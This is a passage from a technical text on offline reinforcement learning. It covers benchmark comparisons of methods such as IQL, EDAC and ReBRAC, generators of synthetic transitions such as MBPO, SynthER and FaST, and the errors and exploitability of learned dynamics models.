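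The same contrast appears in D4RL's AntMaze tasks, in which a four-legged robot must cross a maze. The medium and large datasets contain few or no near-optimal trajectories. Over six AntMaze datasets, a one-step method scored 125 in total and IQL scored 378. Locomotion scores are a weak test of stitching, since over nine datasets the one-step method scored 685 in total, IQL scored 692, and copying the best tenth of the trajectories scored 666.

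The example assumes that two journeys pass through exactly the same state. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) points out that this rarely happens outside small or highly constrained problems. The value network has to treat similar states as the same, so stitching also depends on generalisation. If two recorded positions are close together but on opposite sides of a wall, the agent can't move directly from one journey to the other.

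### Taking the lowest of many estimates

Separately trained networks tend to agree where they have data and to differ where they don't. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, built a method on this, called SAC-N, by giving soft actor-critic *N* critics and using the lowest estimate. Leaving out SAC's bonus for random behaviour, the target is

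r + γ · minⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a′), with j = 1, …, N

If the networks' estimates follow a normal distribution, the lowest is on average about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean with two networks, 1.6 with ten, 2.3 with fifty and 3.0 with five hundred. Extra pessimism therefore soon requires many more networks. SAC-N needed 500 on hopper-medium.

An and colleagues traced this to networks that are too similar. If their values all slope the same way as an action moves away from a recorded one, the networks give the unrecorded action similar values, and taking the minimum hardly penalises it. Their ensemble-diversified actor-critic (EDAC) adds a term that penalises aligned slopes at recorded actions. EDAC scored slightly better than SAC-N across 18 locomotion datasets and needed fewer than 50 networks on the hopper tasks.

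An ensemble penalises an unfamiliar action only to the extent that its members disagree about the action's value. On medium datasets, SAC-N and EDAC therefore chose from a wider range of actions than CQL did. This freedom is risky when data are scarce. On pen-human, which has only 5,000 transitions, SAC-N scored 9.5, below behaviour cloning's 25.8, although EDAC reached 52.1.

### A simple baseline

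TD3+BC is an actor-critic method that stays near the recorded actions by penalising distance from them. It needs no generative model or large ensemble. Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues updated it as ReBRAC in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The actor maximises Q(s, π(s)) − β₁(π(s) − a)², where *a* is the recorded action, and the critic's target subtracts a similar penalty for the next action, with its own weight. ReBRAC also uses layer normalisation, deeper networks and, depending on the task, larger batches or a higher discount factor.

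| Method | Average, 18 locomotion datasets | Average, 6 AntMaze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 70.3 | 28.7 |
| IQL | 72.9 | 58.3 |
| CQL | 73.6 | 50.6 |
| ReBRAC | 81.2 | 76.8 |
| EDAC | 85.2 | does not solve the harder mazes |

Tarasov and colleagues retuned TD3+BC and IQL for this comparison but took CQL's scores from other papers, and the EDAC average comes from An and colleagues, so small gaps between scores mean little. The ablations are more informative. Averaged over all three task families, ReBRAC scored 72.2. Removing the actor's penalty, which keeps the policy near the data, cut this to 11.4, and removing layer normalisation, which stops values from exploding, cut it to 38.0. Removing the critic's penalty left it at 71.5.

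### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On several hopper datasets, policies trained on these false rewards beat both the behaviour policy and behaviour cloning, and some beat policies trained on the true rewards. The hopper also stayed upright for longer, though none of the false rewards encouraged that.

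Pessimism explains this. A sufficiently pessimistic method assigns a lower value to leaving the data than to anything inside them, so even with zero reward everywhere it chooses actions after which the data continue. Li and colleagues call this preference a survival instinct. In hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls, and in hopper-medium an episode's score is almost proportional to its length. An agent that only stays where data exist therefore has to hop fairly well.

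This requires data in which policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour also perform well. Every halfcheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps however badly the robot runs, and policies trained there with the wrong rewards mostly performed, at best, about as well as cloning or the behaviour policy. Training with the wrong rewards also generally gave worse results than training with the true rewards on the medium-replay datasets of hopper and walker2d, where the recorded behaviour is varied and a policy can stay within the data in many ways. Among the methods, ATAC and PSPI, which are provably pessimistic, were the most robust, IQL was sometimes robust, and CQL failed almost completely on walker2d.

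A high hopper score is therefore poor evidence that a method has learned from its rewards. Li and colleagues advise also training each method on wrong rewards. The difference between its scores with the correct and wrong rewards is a better measure of what the rewards contributed. The same caution applies to methods that use synthetic transitions, because the theory covers several pessimistic model-based algorithms.

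The result also implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, visit only safe states if the data cover only safe states and some policy can stay within them. Li and colleagues tested this by deleting every transition with a safety cost from a benchmark and training ATAC and PSPI on the rest. The agents generally incurred low safety costs, except on one group of tasks where other methods also did poorly. Li and colleagues warn that a dataset can also be biased against the user's aim, and then even correct rewards may not produce the right behaviour.

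### Where the methods stand in 2025 and 2026

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, found no method that was strong across all datasets. They also argue that many published scores are not comparable, because researchers tune their methods by running policies in the simulator and seldom report how many they tried. That number can change which method scores higher. In the ReBRAC paper's own locomotion tests, ReBRAC scored below IQL with a single randomly chosen setting (62.0 against 65.0 on average) but above it with the best of ten (75.6 against 73.6). The single-setting scores are the relevant comparison when nobody can try ten policies first.

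Newer work often uses OGBench, a harder collection of maze and manipulation tasks, on which IQL scores far below newer methods. In a comparison of eight methods in *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026), IQL scored 27, 1, 0 and 0 on four tasks with two cubes, while the best scores were 97, 84, 93 and 30. ReBRAC comes closer to newer methods. On four large-maze tasks in *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it scored 91, 88, 51 and 84, while the paper's own method, which represents the policy with a more flexible generative model, scored 94, 86, 97.5 and 89.5.

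The best recent result in this family comes from *ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026), which still pulls the actor towards recorded actions but drops the critic's penalty and gives the actor a generative network that can represent several distinct good actions in one state. It averaged 74.8 over ten OGBench categories, against 52.3 for the next-best method, and 90.2 on AntMaze. Developing it took about 600 trial configurations on six tasks, followed by a choice among 16 settings for new environments. Papers on learned models still compare against the older methods. For example, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) compares its method with IQL and ReBRAC on 50 tasks.

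### What the data do not contain

Suppose the stitching example also had a step from B to F, with a reward of 20, that was never recorded. BCQ's generator is unlikely to propose this step, and CQL lowers its value. IQL's V(B) cannot exceed 10, the value of the best recorded action. An ensemble has no data on the step and penalises it unless its critics' estimates happen to agree. The agent therefore goes to E and earns 10 instead of 20.

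Scores on hopper-random are consistent with this limit: 5.3 for CQL, 8.1 for ReBRAC, 10.1 for IQL and 25.3 for EDAC. Almost no recorded segment contains good hopping, so there is little useful behavior to stitch together. Some tasks also require going outside the recorded data. A dynamics model can at least predict where the step from B would lead, although it has to learn that from the same records.

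## How synthetic transitions are generated

In the stitching example, nobody recorded the step from B to F, so no update corrects its value. A synthetic transition can fill this gap. If a learned model predicts that the step leads to F with a reward of 20, the agent can add that prediction to the recorded transitions and train on all of them alike. This helps only if the prediction is right, and the model has to learn from the same incomplete records.

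Some generators simulate one step at a time, with the current policy choosing the actions. Others learn the distribution of the recorded data and sample complete transitions or trajectories from it.

### Simulating one step at a time

The step-by-step approach goes back to Dyna, which Richard Sutton described in 1990 and 1991. A Dyna agent uses each real step to update both its values and a model of the environment. Between real steps, it simulates single steps from states it has already visited and learns from those too. Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *When to Trust Your Model*, uses neural networks and longer rollouts, with Dyna as the one-step case. The procedure is:

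1. Train an ensemble of networks on the recorded transitions to predict the next state and reward.
2. Draw a recorded state at random.
3. Let the current policy choose an action, and sample the result from one of the networks. Continue from the predicted state until the rollout has *k* steps.
4. Store the simulated transitions apart from the real ones.
5. Train the actor and critic with SAC, usually on a mixture of both stores, and return to step 2 with the updated policy.

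Even a one-step rollout pairs a recorded state with an action that the policy selects but the dataset does not contain for that state, and gives the critic a target for that pair.

MBPO is an online method, so its agent also keeps acting in the environment and retraining the networks on the results. On a simulated four-legged robot, it needed 300,000 real steps to match what SAC achieved with 3 million. On the hopper, SAC without synthetic data learned only slightly faster when it made as many updates per real step as MBPO, so extra training on the same data doesn't explain the gain. These results show that a model can reduce the amount of real data needed, but they are weak evidence about offline learning. If MBPO's policy exploits a mistake in the model, the agent soon tries the action and records the real outcome, whereas offline versions generate transitions the same way without that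 correction.

### The settings of a rollout

Each network in the ensemble predicts a normal distribution, with a mean and a variance for every state variable and for the reward. If patients respond very differently to the same dose, the network can learn a large variance for that response. This variance captures randomness in the environment but not uncertainty from limited data. To capture that uncertainty, MBPO trains several networks on different random resamples of the data, so that their predictions can differ where data are scarce. It then picks a network at random for each prediction, and *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) describes repeating this draw at every step of a rollout. A policy therefore can't rely on the same network's error throughout a rollout.

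Janner and colleagues used seven networks. In *FaST*, Campa, Das and Das (2026) tested how much each added network helps when the predictions are averaged. On held-out hopper transitions, one network explained 83 per cent of the variation in how the state changed, three explained 86 per cent and seven 88 per cent. Most of the gain comes from the first few networks. But the held-out transitions came from the same dataset, so these figures are weak evidence of accuracy in regions the data does not cover.

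The rollout length *k* limits how far the simulation can move from the data. Longer rollouts reach more new states, but their errors compound. On the hopper, Janner and colleagues kept *k* at 1 for the first 20 rounds of training, then raised it steadily to 15 by round 100 as the model improved. Keeping *k* at 1 throughout preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but produced worse policies than short ones, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful.

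According to *Policy-Guided Diffusion* (Jackson, Matthews and colleagues, 2024), methods of this kind typically use rollouts of no more than five steps, which makes it hard to choose where to start them. Rollouts from the beginning of an episode cover only its first five steps, while a hopper episode can last 1,000. Rollouts from any recorded state can cover the whole episode, but they start from states the behaviour policy visited, and a better policy might visit different ones. Short rollouts therefore stay close to the recorded states.

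The last setting is the share of real data in each training batch. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that synthetic transitions often outnumber real ones by 5 to 20 times once the model is good enough, so real data make up roughly 5 to 17 per cent of the mixture. The real transitions limit the damage from a biased model because the critic still has to fit the observed outcomes for recorded pairs. They do not protect unrecorded pairs, whose targets come only from the model.

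### Sampling single transitions

A generator can also ignore the current policy and produce transitions that resemble the recorded ones. Synthetic Experience Replay (SynthER), by Lu, Ball and colleagues (2023), does this with a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise added to recorded transitions. To produce a new transition, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in 128 steps. It generates the state, action, reward and next state together, so no transition depends on an earlier one and errors can't accumulate along a rollout.

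Lu and colleagues replaced each D4RL dataset with 5 million transitions generated by a diffusion model and trained existing offline methods on those alone. Average locomotion scores hardly changed. TD3+BC scored 60.0 with generated data and 59.0 with real data, IQL scored 63.7 and 62.1, and EDAC scored 92.6 and 92.9. The quality of the generator matters, since TD3+BC scored 45.9 on halfcheetah-medium-replay with data from the diffusion model but 27.1 and 24.3 with data from two older kinds of generative network.

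SynthER is more useful when data are scarce. On walker2d-medium-expert, agents came close to their original performance when the generator was trained on only 3 per cent of the transitions. More synthetic data also helped TD3+BC benefit from larger networks, raising its average score to 65.9, compared with 59.5 for the same networks trained on the real data. Neither result required new observations from the environment. Lu and colleagues suggest that the extra data reduce overfitting, which would explain why a dataset that already has a million transitions gains little.

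SynthER generates transitions that differ from the recorded ones. Lu and colleagues measured each generated transition's distance from the nearest recorded one and used the simulator to check whether its outcome was correct. SynthER's transitions were farther from the data than copies made by adding small random noise to real transitions, but they were more accurate. Adding noise to a hopper's joint angles can break the relation between its position and its speed, which a diffusion model learns from the data.

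### Sampling trajectories

SynthER reproduces the behaviour policy's habits along with its data, so a new policy's favourite actions remain rare. Policy-guided diffusion, the method of Jackson and colleagues, generates whole trajectories and pushes them towards the current policy. At each denoising step, it adjusts the actions to make them more probable under that policy, while the diffusion model pulls the whole trajectory back towards the recorded ones. In idealised form, the probability of a generated trajectory τ is proportional to

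p_data(τ) · Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ)

where p_data is its probability under the behaviour policy and the product runs over the steps of the trajectory. If doctors chose drug A nine times out of ten and drug B once, and the new policy reverses these proportions, the two factors cancel and the generator produces A and B equally often, leaving aside what happens later. A drug that the doctors would never have chosen has probability zero and stays there, however much the policy favours it.

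TD3+BC scored 11.2 per cent higher on the locomotion tasks with these trajectories than with real data. The trajectories also had smaller dynamics errors than step-by-step rollouts whose actions suited the policy equally well.

Diffusion World Model (DWM), by Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), starts from a recorded state and action and a desired return. It predicts a whole sequence of later states and rewards in one pass, and the critic uses them in a longer target:

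r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} + γᴴQ(s_H, π(s_H))

Here *H* is the number of simulated rewards before the target uses a Q-value. Agents using DWM scored 44 per cent higher than those using one-step models, and their performance held up at 31 steps, by which point the one-step version's had collapsed. The DWM agents did about as well as the corresponding model-free methods.

DWM produces no actions after the first, so most of its output can't serve as ordinary transitions. *DAWM* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) fills in the actions with an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers which action led from one state to the next. Over nine locomotion datasets, this raised the average score from DWM's 67.9 to 74.2 with TD3+BC, and from 63.0 to 69.0 with IQL. But in Lu and colleagues' results, TD3+BC averaged 76.4 on the real versions of the same datasets, so the synthetic trajectories seem to have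 approached real data without improving on it.

### Joining recorded paths

*BiTrajDiff* (Qing, Chi and colleagues, 2026) shows that generators of this kind tend to miss routes between regions that no recorded journey connects. In its example, a dataset covers two rooms and many positions near the narrow doorway between them, but every recorded journey stays in one room. Two earlier methods, one generating forwards and the other backwards, reproduced the movement within each room but rarely crossed the doorway.

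BiTrajDiff picks a recorded state, uses one diffusion model to generate a path leading to it and another to generate a path leading away from it, and joins the two paths at that state. The method assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so any possible past of that state can precede any possible future. An inverse dynamics model supplies the actions, another network supplies the rewards, and filters discard implausible and low-return trajectories.

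Bootstrapping already joins recorded trajectories that meet in the same state. BiTrajDiff can also help when trajectories only pass near each other, because the generated halves can cover the short gap between them. The largest gains were in mazes. On antmaze-large-diverse, IQL's score rose from 18.0 to 63.0 with BiTrajDiff, although it also reached 57.8 with SynthER. Over nine locomotion datasets, IQL averaged 79.1 with real data alone, 82.2 with SynthER and 85.5 with BiTrajDiff.

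In these experiments, Qing and colleagues added 30 synthetic transitions for every 100 real ones. With equal numbers, performance became highly unstable. MBPO typically uses far more synthetic data, and SynthER's agents trained only on synthetic data, so no single proportion suits every generator. Synthetic transitions that faithfully resample the real data can replace it more safely than trajectories selected for being new and high-reward.

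### FaST and the choice of better actions

FaST, released in November 2026, returns to single transitions but generates them in stages. Campa and colleagues factor the probability of a transition by the chain rule:

p(s) · p(a|s) · p(s′|s, a) · p(r|s, a, s′) · p(d|s, a, s′, r)

where *d* records whether the episode ended. Each factor has its own model, suited to the shape of the quantity it predicts:

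- For the state, a sequence of small networks generates one variable at a time, each given the earlier ones.
- For the action, a mixture of 15 normal distributions can represent several different good responses to the same state.
- For the next state, seven networks predict the change from the current state, and FaST averages their predictions.
- A small network predicts the reward, and 50 decision trees decide whether the episode ends, which in these tasks depends on sharp limits such as the hopper's height.

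FaST generates a million transitions over 90 times faster than SynthER, in about 19 seconds instead of 29 minutes. But it takes about three times as long to train, at just over two hours. Agents trained on its transitions did about as well as those trained on SynthER's, scoring 1.7 points higher on average across 18 locomotion comparisons.

Because its stages are separate, FaST can also change the actions without changing the distribution of states. For each generated state, it can draw ten actions from the learned action distribution and keep the one with the highest advantage, Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*), computed with value functions that IQL learned from the same dataset. It then predicts the consequences of that action as usual. This is similar to how BCQ chooses among likely actions, except that FaST does it when generating data rather than when acting.

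With this best-of-10 rule, agents outscored those trained on real data in 11 of 12 medium and medium-replay settings, and the average gain across all 12 was 8.9 points. The largest gain was on hopper-medium-replay, where TD3+BC rose from 62.4 to 90.8. Generating five times as much data and keeping the 20% with the highest advantages gained only 4.2 points on average, probably because it also discarded states. Ten candidates are more than necessary, since in one test the score rose from 79.1 with one candidate to 90.0 with five, but only to 90.7 with ten and 91.2 with twenty.

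Both learners in these tests partly imitate the actions in their data, so better actions in the data lead fairly directly to a better policy. The approach may help a learner that already searches more freely less. On the three medium datasets, TD3+BC scored 53.0, 77.0 and 87.8 with best-of-10 data, while in Lu and colleagues' tests EDAC scored 67.7, 101.7 and 93.4 with real data.

The rule can also hurt performance because it relies on estimated values. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, TD3+BC fell from 88.6 with real data to 65.8, and on hopper-medium-expert, IQL fell from 79.9 to 44.2. Keeping the best fifth of a larger sample failed on the same datasets, which suggests the value estimates are the cause. Campa and colleagues suspect that values fitted to a mixture of two policies can be higher for the weaker policy's actions than for the expert's. However, the rule helped slightly on walker2d-medium-expert,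 so the mixture alone doesn't explain the failures.

### Filling in, joining and entering new regions

All these methods add transitions that nobody recorded, but they differ greatly in how far they go beyond the data. Some generate more points among the recorded ones, some connect recorded paths across a short gap, and others predict the results of actions or states that have no close neighbours in the data.

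| Method | What it generates | Where the actions come from | What it mainly does |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPO-style rollouts | *k* steps from a recorded state | current policy | fills in, joins and can enter new regions |
| SynthER | single transitions | recorded behaviour | fills in |
| Policy-guided diffusion | whole trajectories | recorded behaviour, shifted towards the current policy | fills in where the policy is likely to go |
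| DWM and DAWM | many steps from a recorded state and action | recorded behaviour, shifted towards high returns | fills in along promising paths |
| BiTrajDiff | a past and a future around a recorded state | inferred from the generated states | joins |
| FaST | single transitions | recorded behaviour, or the best of several likely actions | fills in, with better actions |

Designers of diffusion generators mostly try to keep synthetic data close to the records, so the generators' success isn't evidence that synthetic data are safe far from them. FaST deliberately avoids extrapolation by keeping every state variable within its recorded range, although a hip angle and a knee angle that are each within range can still form an unfamiliar posture. Only step-by-step rollouts routinely generate transitions for actions just because the current policy selects them. A policy chosen for its high estimated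 values will often select actions that the data don't cover.

### Why a model might generalise better than a Q-function

A dynamics model and a Q-function are both neural networks trained on the same transitions. As Jackson and colleagues observe, relying on the model instead of the Q-function moves the problem of unseen inputs into the model. This doesn't automatically make the problem easier, but there are reasons to expect a model to generalize better.

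A dynamics model is trained by supervised learning, with the recorded next states as fixed targets, so its training lacks the feedback that can make Q-values diverge. Each transition also provides a training signal for every state variable, even when the reward is zero, while a Q-function learns little from a zero-reward transition until value has propagated back from a rewarding state.

What a model predicts may also be simpler than what a value function predicts. The effect of pushing a robot's leg depends on the forces acting at that moment, and the same physical laws apply in every state. But the value of the push depends on everything that follows, including the policy's later choices. Similarly, moving one wall in a maze can change the value of every step, but it changes where a step leads only beside the wall's old or new position.

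Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, make part of this argument precise. They consider a class of possible deterministic environments with known rewards and a dataset D from one of them. One way to use the data is to keep every environment that agrees with the recorded transitions and compute its optimal Q-function. Call the resulting set H_M(D). The other is to start from the optimal Q-functions of all the environments and keep those that satisfy the Bellman equation on the recorded transitions. Call that set H_B(D). The theorem states that

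H_M(D) ⊆ H_B(D)

so learning a model first never leaves more possibilities open, and in some problems it leaves fewer.

In one example, a car's steering may be normal or reversed, and the dataset contains one left turn of the wheel in an empty car park, after which the car went left. A model learner infers that the steering is normal and can predict what the same turn will do on a mountain road. A value learner learns only that the turn was worth as much as the place it led to. If both sides of the car park are equally good, that value fits reversed steering just as well, so it doesn't show whether a left turn on the mountain is safe.

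### The maze test

The theorem compares sets of possible functions and does not establish which function a neural network will actually learn. Young and colleagues therefore ran an offline test in a three-by-three maze with the goal in one corner. The agent's input showed its position, the goal and all the walls. Every dataset contained all possible transitions in mazes with a single wall. They tested the agents in mazes with two walls and varied how many transitions from those mazes the dataset included.

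One agent trained directly on the data, and two others trained on rollouts that a learned model generated from recorded states. An agent failed if, in at least one cell of a test maze, most of its 30 training runs produced a policy that made the wrong move.

| Data from the two-wall mazes | Q-learning on the data | One-step rollouts | Ten-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| every transition | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
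| only steps along the path to the goal | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| only steps from the cell farthest from the goal | fails | fails | succeeds |
| none | fails | fails | fails |

When the data contained only the path to the goal, the Q-function had to extrapolate the values of the other moves. In one cell, the correct move was right, but moving up from that cell was better in every one-wall maze, so the Q-function wrongly gave moving up the higher value. The model only had to learn that a move succeeds unless a wall blocks it, so it could simulate the missing moves correctly. Ten-step rollouts from a single recorded cell could find the whole route.

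This is direct evidence that synthetic transitions can be correct in states absent from the data, but it is a very favourable case. The one-wall mazes included every move from every cell, both with and without a wall in the way, so the two-wall mazes were new combinations of situations already in the data. Still, all the agents failed when the data contained no two-wall mazes, because rollouts that start from recorded states could not reach one.

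There is also some evidence from continuous control, where Janner and colleagues trained a model on data from one policy and tested it on policies from later in training. The model's error grew as the policies moved away from the original, but more slowly when it had been trained on more data. A larger dataset therefore improved predictions near the data as well as within it. The policies changed gradually, so the test didn't measure how accurate the model would be after a sudden jump to unfamiliar actions.

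### When the advantage disappears

A learned model has no advantage when the environment has no structure for it to learn. If each state-action pair could lead anywhere, regardless of where the others lead, Young and colleagues' two sets are equal. They tested this online in an open grid where the input gave each cell a separate label, so the model had to memorise every move. Replaying the real transitions worked better than using the model, and the gap widened as the grid grew. In larger tasks with reusable rules, such as random mazes, the learned model usually did better. The model also has no advantage when both it and the value function are linear, because evaluating a policy through the fitted model gives the same values as learning from the data directly.

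A smooth network can also blur sharp changes in reward. In one of Young and colleagues' tasks, the agent earned a reward only when the ends of several pipes were all active at once. The learned models predicted partial rewards when most of them were active. These false rewards guided the agent towards the solution, and some agents trained in a learned model did better than agents trained in a perfect one. But the agents were online and could check their progress against real rewards. An offline agent might settle for activating most of the pipes and earn no real reward.

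Regular physics doesn't help if the relevant part of it is missing from the data. In the stay-or-jump example, the dataset contains no jumps, so the model can't learn what a jump does. If it predicts that jumping works like staying, with a reward of 1 and a return to the same state, the agent values both actions at 10. The estimates no longer explode, as they could when a Q-network extrapolated the value of jumping directly, but the agent has no reason to prefer staying, and it earns 0 if it jumps.

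## Errors that a learned model brings in

The wrong guess about jumping shows the simplest error a learned model can make, a wrong prediction for a single step, far from the data. Other errors come from how the agent trains and uses the model. In a rollout, each prediction becomes the input to the next, so errors can compound. Optimising a policy in the model favours policies that benefit from the model's mistakes, which researchers call model exploitation. The model also learns to make the recorded outcomes likely, although what matters is the return of the resulting policy. This is called objective mismatch.

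### The cost of a wrong prediction

Some wrong predictions cost nothing and others are disastrous. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, start from a formula for the exact cost, the telescoping lemma. It assumes that the model has the right rewards and errs only about next states. Let V(*s*) be the policy's true value in state *s*, the expected return from *s* in the real environment. The one-step error in value is

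G(s, a) = E_model[V(s′)] − E_real[V(s′)]

The first average is over the next states the model predicts, and the second is over those the environment produces. Both use the real value function, so G is how much better off the agent would be if it landed where the model predicts.

To get from one step to a whole return, let W_j be the expected return when the model supplies the first *j* transitions and the real environment supplies all the rest. W₀ is then the policy's real return, J_real, and as *j* grows, W_j approaches its return in the model, J_model. W_j and W_{j+1} share their first *j* transitions and differ only in where the next one comes from, so

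W_{j+1} − W_j = γ^{j+1} · E[G(s_j, a_j)]

where the average is over the state-action pairs that the policy reaches after *j* steps in the model. Adding up these differences cancels every W except the first and the last, which gives the lemma:

J_model − J_real = γ · Σ_j γʲ · E[G(s_j, a_j)]

Suppose a treatment earns a reward of 1 at each step while the patient stays well, but carries a 0.5 per cent risk at each step of a permanent decline, after which every reward is −1. At γ = 0.99, its true return is 33.8. If none of the recorded patients declined, a model may predict that nobody ever does, which gives a return of 100. A decline lowers a patient's true value from 33.8 to −100, so G is 0.005 × 133.8 = 0.669. In the model the patient stays well forever, so the discounted sum of G is 66.9. Multiplying by γ gives 66.2, which equals the gap between 100 and 33.8.

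### A bound of 99 on returns of at most 100

Nobody can compute G offline, because it depends on the real value function and the real transitions. Yu and colleagues therefore replace V with its largest possible value, r_max/(1 − γ), and measure the model's error by D, the sum over next states of the absolute differences between predicted and true probabilities. D is twice the total variation distance as usually defined. In the treatment example D is 0.01, because the model overestimates the probability of staying well by 0.005 and underestimates the probability of declining by the same amount.

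With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, no value can exceed 100 in size. If D is 0.01 at every step, G is at most 100 × 0.01 = 1, and its discounted sum is at most 100. The bound is then

|J_model − J_real| ≤ 0.99 × 100 × 1 = 99

on returns that cannot exceed 100. A model that misplaces half a per cent of the probability at each step could, as far as this bound can tell, be almost worthless for judging a policy. Most of this comes from the factor 1/(1 − γ)², as in the bound on extrapolation error. At γ = 0.9, the same model error gives a bound of 0.9 on returns of at most 10.

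The bound is loose because it assumes that all misplaced probability moves the agent from the worst possible state to the best, at every step. Real errors often move it between states of similar value, and overestimates at some steps offset underestimates at others. If the model confuses two kinds of patient who would do equally well, G is zero however large D is. But the treatment example shows that a small error in the wrong place can come close to the bound.

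The lemma is more useful than the number because it shows that a model needs to be accurate only in the states the policy visits, and only about differences that affect value. It also averages the error over states that the policy visits in the model, which an agent can generate without acting in the environment. If the agent could estimate the model's error along these rollouts, it could favour policies that earn a high return where the error is small. MOPO does this by subtracting an error estimate from the reward.

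### Low error on the data, high error for the policy

The usual measure of a model is its average error on transitions like the recorded ones, which can differ greatly from its error on the transitions a new policy would produce. Suppose one region supplies 0.1 per cent of the data, and the model's error is D = 1 (half the maximum) in that region and zero elsewhere. Its average error on the data is then 0.001, but the average error is 0.5, or 500 times as high, under a policy that spends half its time in that region.

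Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put this ratio into a guarantee. They fit a model to a fixed batch, find a policy π̂ that does well in the model, and compare it with any other policy π′. Apart from the error of the optimisation itself, π̂ falls short of π′ by at most

½ (c_π̂ + c_π′) · γR/(1 − γ)² · ε

ε is the model's average error on the data distribution, measured the same way as D, and R is the difference between the highest and lowest reward. For each policy, *c* is the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair occurs in the data. The bound is tight, meaning the shortfall is exactly this large in some problems.

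No method can avoid the ratio for π′, because an agent can't expect to match a policy that spends most of its time in regions with little data. Ross and Bagnell identify the ratio for π̂ as the real drawback of learning from a batch. Nobody knows π̂ before training, and the model may badly underestimate the costs of a rarely sampled region, which leads the optimisation to favour policies that go there. If the data come from running a single base policy, the ratio has no upper limit, and π̂ can be arbitrarily worse than that base policy even when the model fits the data well.

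They tested this on a simulated helicopter, using linear models that could not represent its dynamics exactly. The data came from random disturbances around the desired flight path, from an expert controller, or from the expert with noise added to its controls. In each of two hovering tests, fitting a model to a batch led to a good controller with only one of the three data sources. An iterative method that drew half its data from flights under its own current controller succeeded with all three, given enough rounds, and eventually outperformed the expert. This is the model-based version of letting the passive agent in the tandem experiments play some of its own games, and neither is possible offline.

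### Compounding errors

A rollout starts from a recorded state, where the model is usually most accurate, and moves away from it one prediction at a time. If *f* is the model, the first predicted state is f(s₀, a₀) and the second is f(f(s₀, a₀), a₁). Each prediction includes the errors of earlier ones and adds its own.

How fast the total grows depends on what the system does to a small displacement. Suppose each prediction adds an error of 0.01 and the system multiplies any existing error by a factor ρ at every step:

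| ρ | Error after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

A hanging pendulum with friction is like the first row, because the effect of a small push dies away. A pole balanced on end is more like the last row.

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, found the same pattern with neural networks. They built artificial systems with a chosen ρ, trained models on 100 trajectories and tested them on 100 others, giving each model the recorded actions and letting it predict the states. In stable systems the error soon levelled off. It rose quickly as ρ approached 1, and above 1 it diverged so fast that they could not compute it. Random noise in the system made predictions less accurate but didn't make them diverge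 faster. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 didn't make them diverge faster either, as long as the strength of the dynamics stayed the same.

The choice of model mattered less than the system being modelled, and the model that predicted best on one simulated robot was often not the best on another. This makes it less likely that a better network will make long rollouts safe on an unstable robot. Lambert and colleagues also report that, in most cases, the predictions were already useless for control by the time their error levelled off.

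These tests measured how far a predicted trajectory departs from one particular real trajectory, which is a stricter standard than training requires. A critic learns from each synthetic transition separately. If an early error puts the simulated hopper in a slightly different posture, later transitions can still be correct for that posture. In the telescoping lemma, the early error counts once, according to the real value of the state it leads to, and later steps add no error if they are correct given where they start. Compounding is harmful when a displacement changes the value greatly, as when the hopper falls instead of standing, or when it takes the rollout into states where the next one-step prediction is worse.

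### Model exploitation

The errors described so far could as easily make a policy look worse as better. But optimisation favours policies with high returns in the model, and the highest of these returns tends to be an overestimate, just as the highest of several noisy Q-values does. Further optimisation can then raise the predicted return by relying more heavily on the model's errors.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines this precisely. A model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. The paper proves that, if the set of policies includes every small variation of some policy, a model avoids such reversals only by ranking all the policies exactly as the real environment does or giving them all the same value. Any other model reverses at least one pair, so its errors can't be limited to treating some unequal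 policies as equal. A small change to some policy in the set will raise its return in the model and lower it in reality. Restricting the set to policies that are close to optimal doesn't prevent this.

The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and it shows only that a reversal exists. The reversal may be tiny and may never come up in training. A second theorem is more practical because it limits the size of reversals. For γ = 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1, and a model that misplaces 0.5 per cent of the probability, the limit is 66.2, the same as the gap in the treatment example. A reversal that large occurs if the example includes a second treatment that is perfectly safe but to which the model wrongly assigns the 0.5 per cent risk. The model then predicts returns of 100 for the dangerous treatment and 33.8 for the safe one, when the true returns are 33.8 and 100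 respectively.

To keep reversals below 2 points with the same model error, the theorem requires 1/(1 − γ) to be at most about 15, which means γ can be at most about 0.93. The paper calls this limit the safe horizon. A lower discount factor makes the model safer to plan with, but it also makes the agent neglect distant outcomes, which may be most of what matters in medicine.

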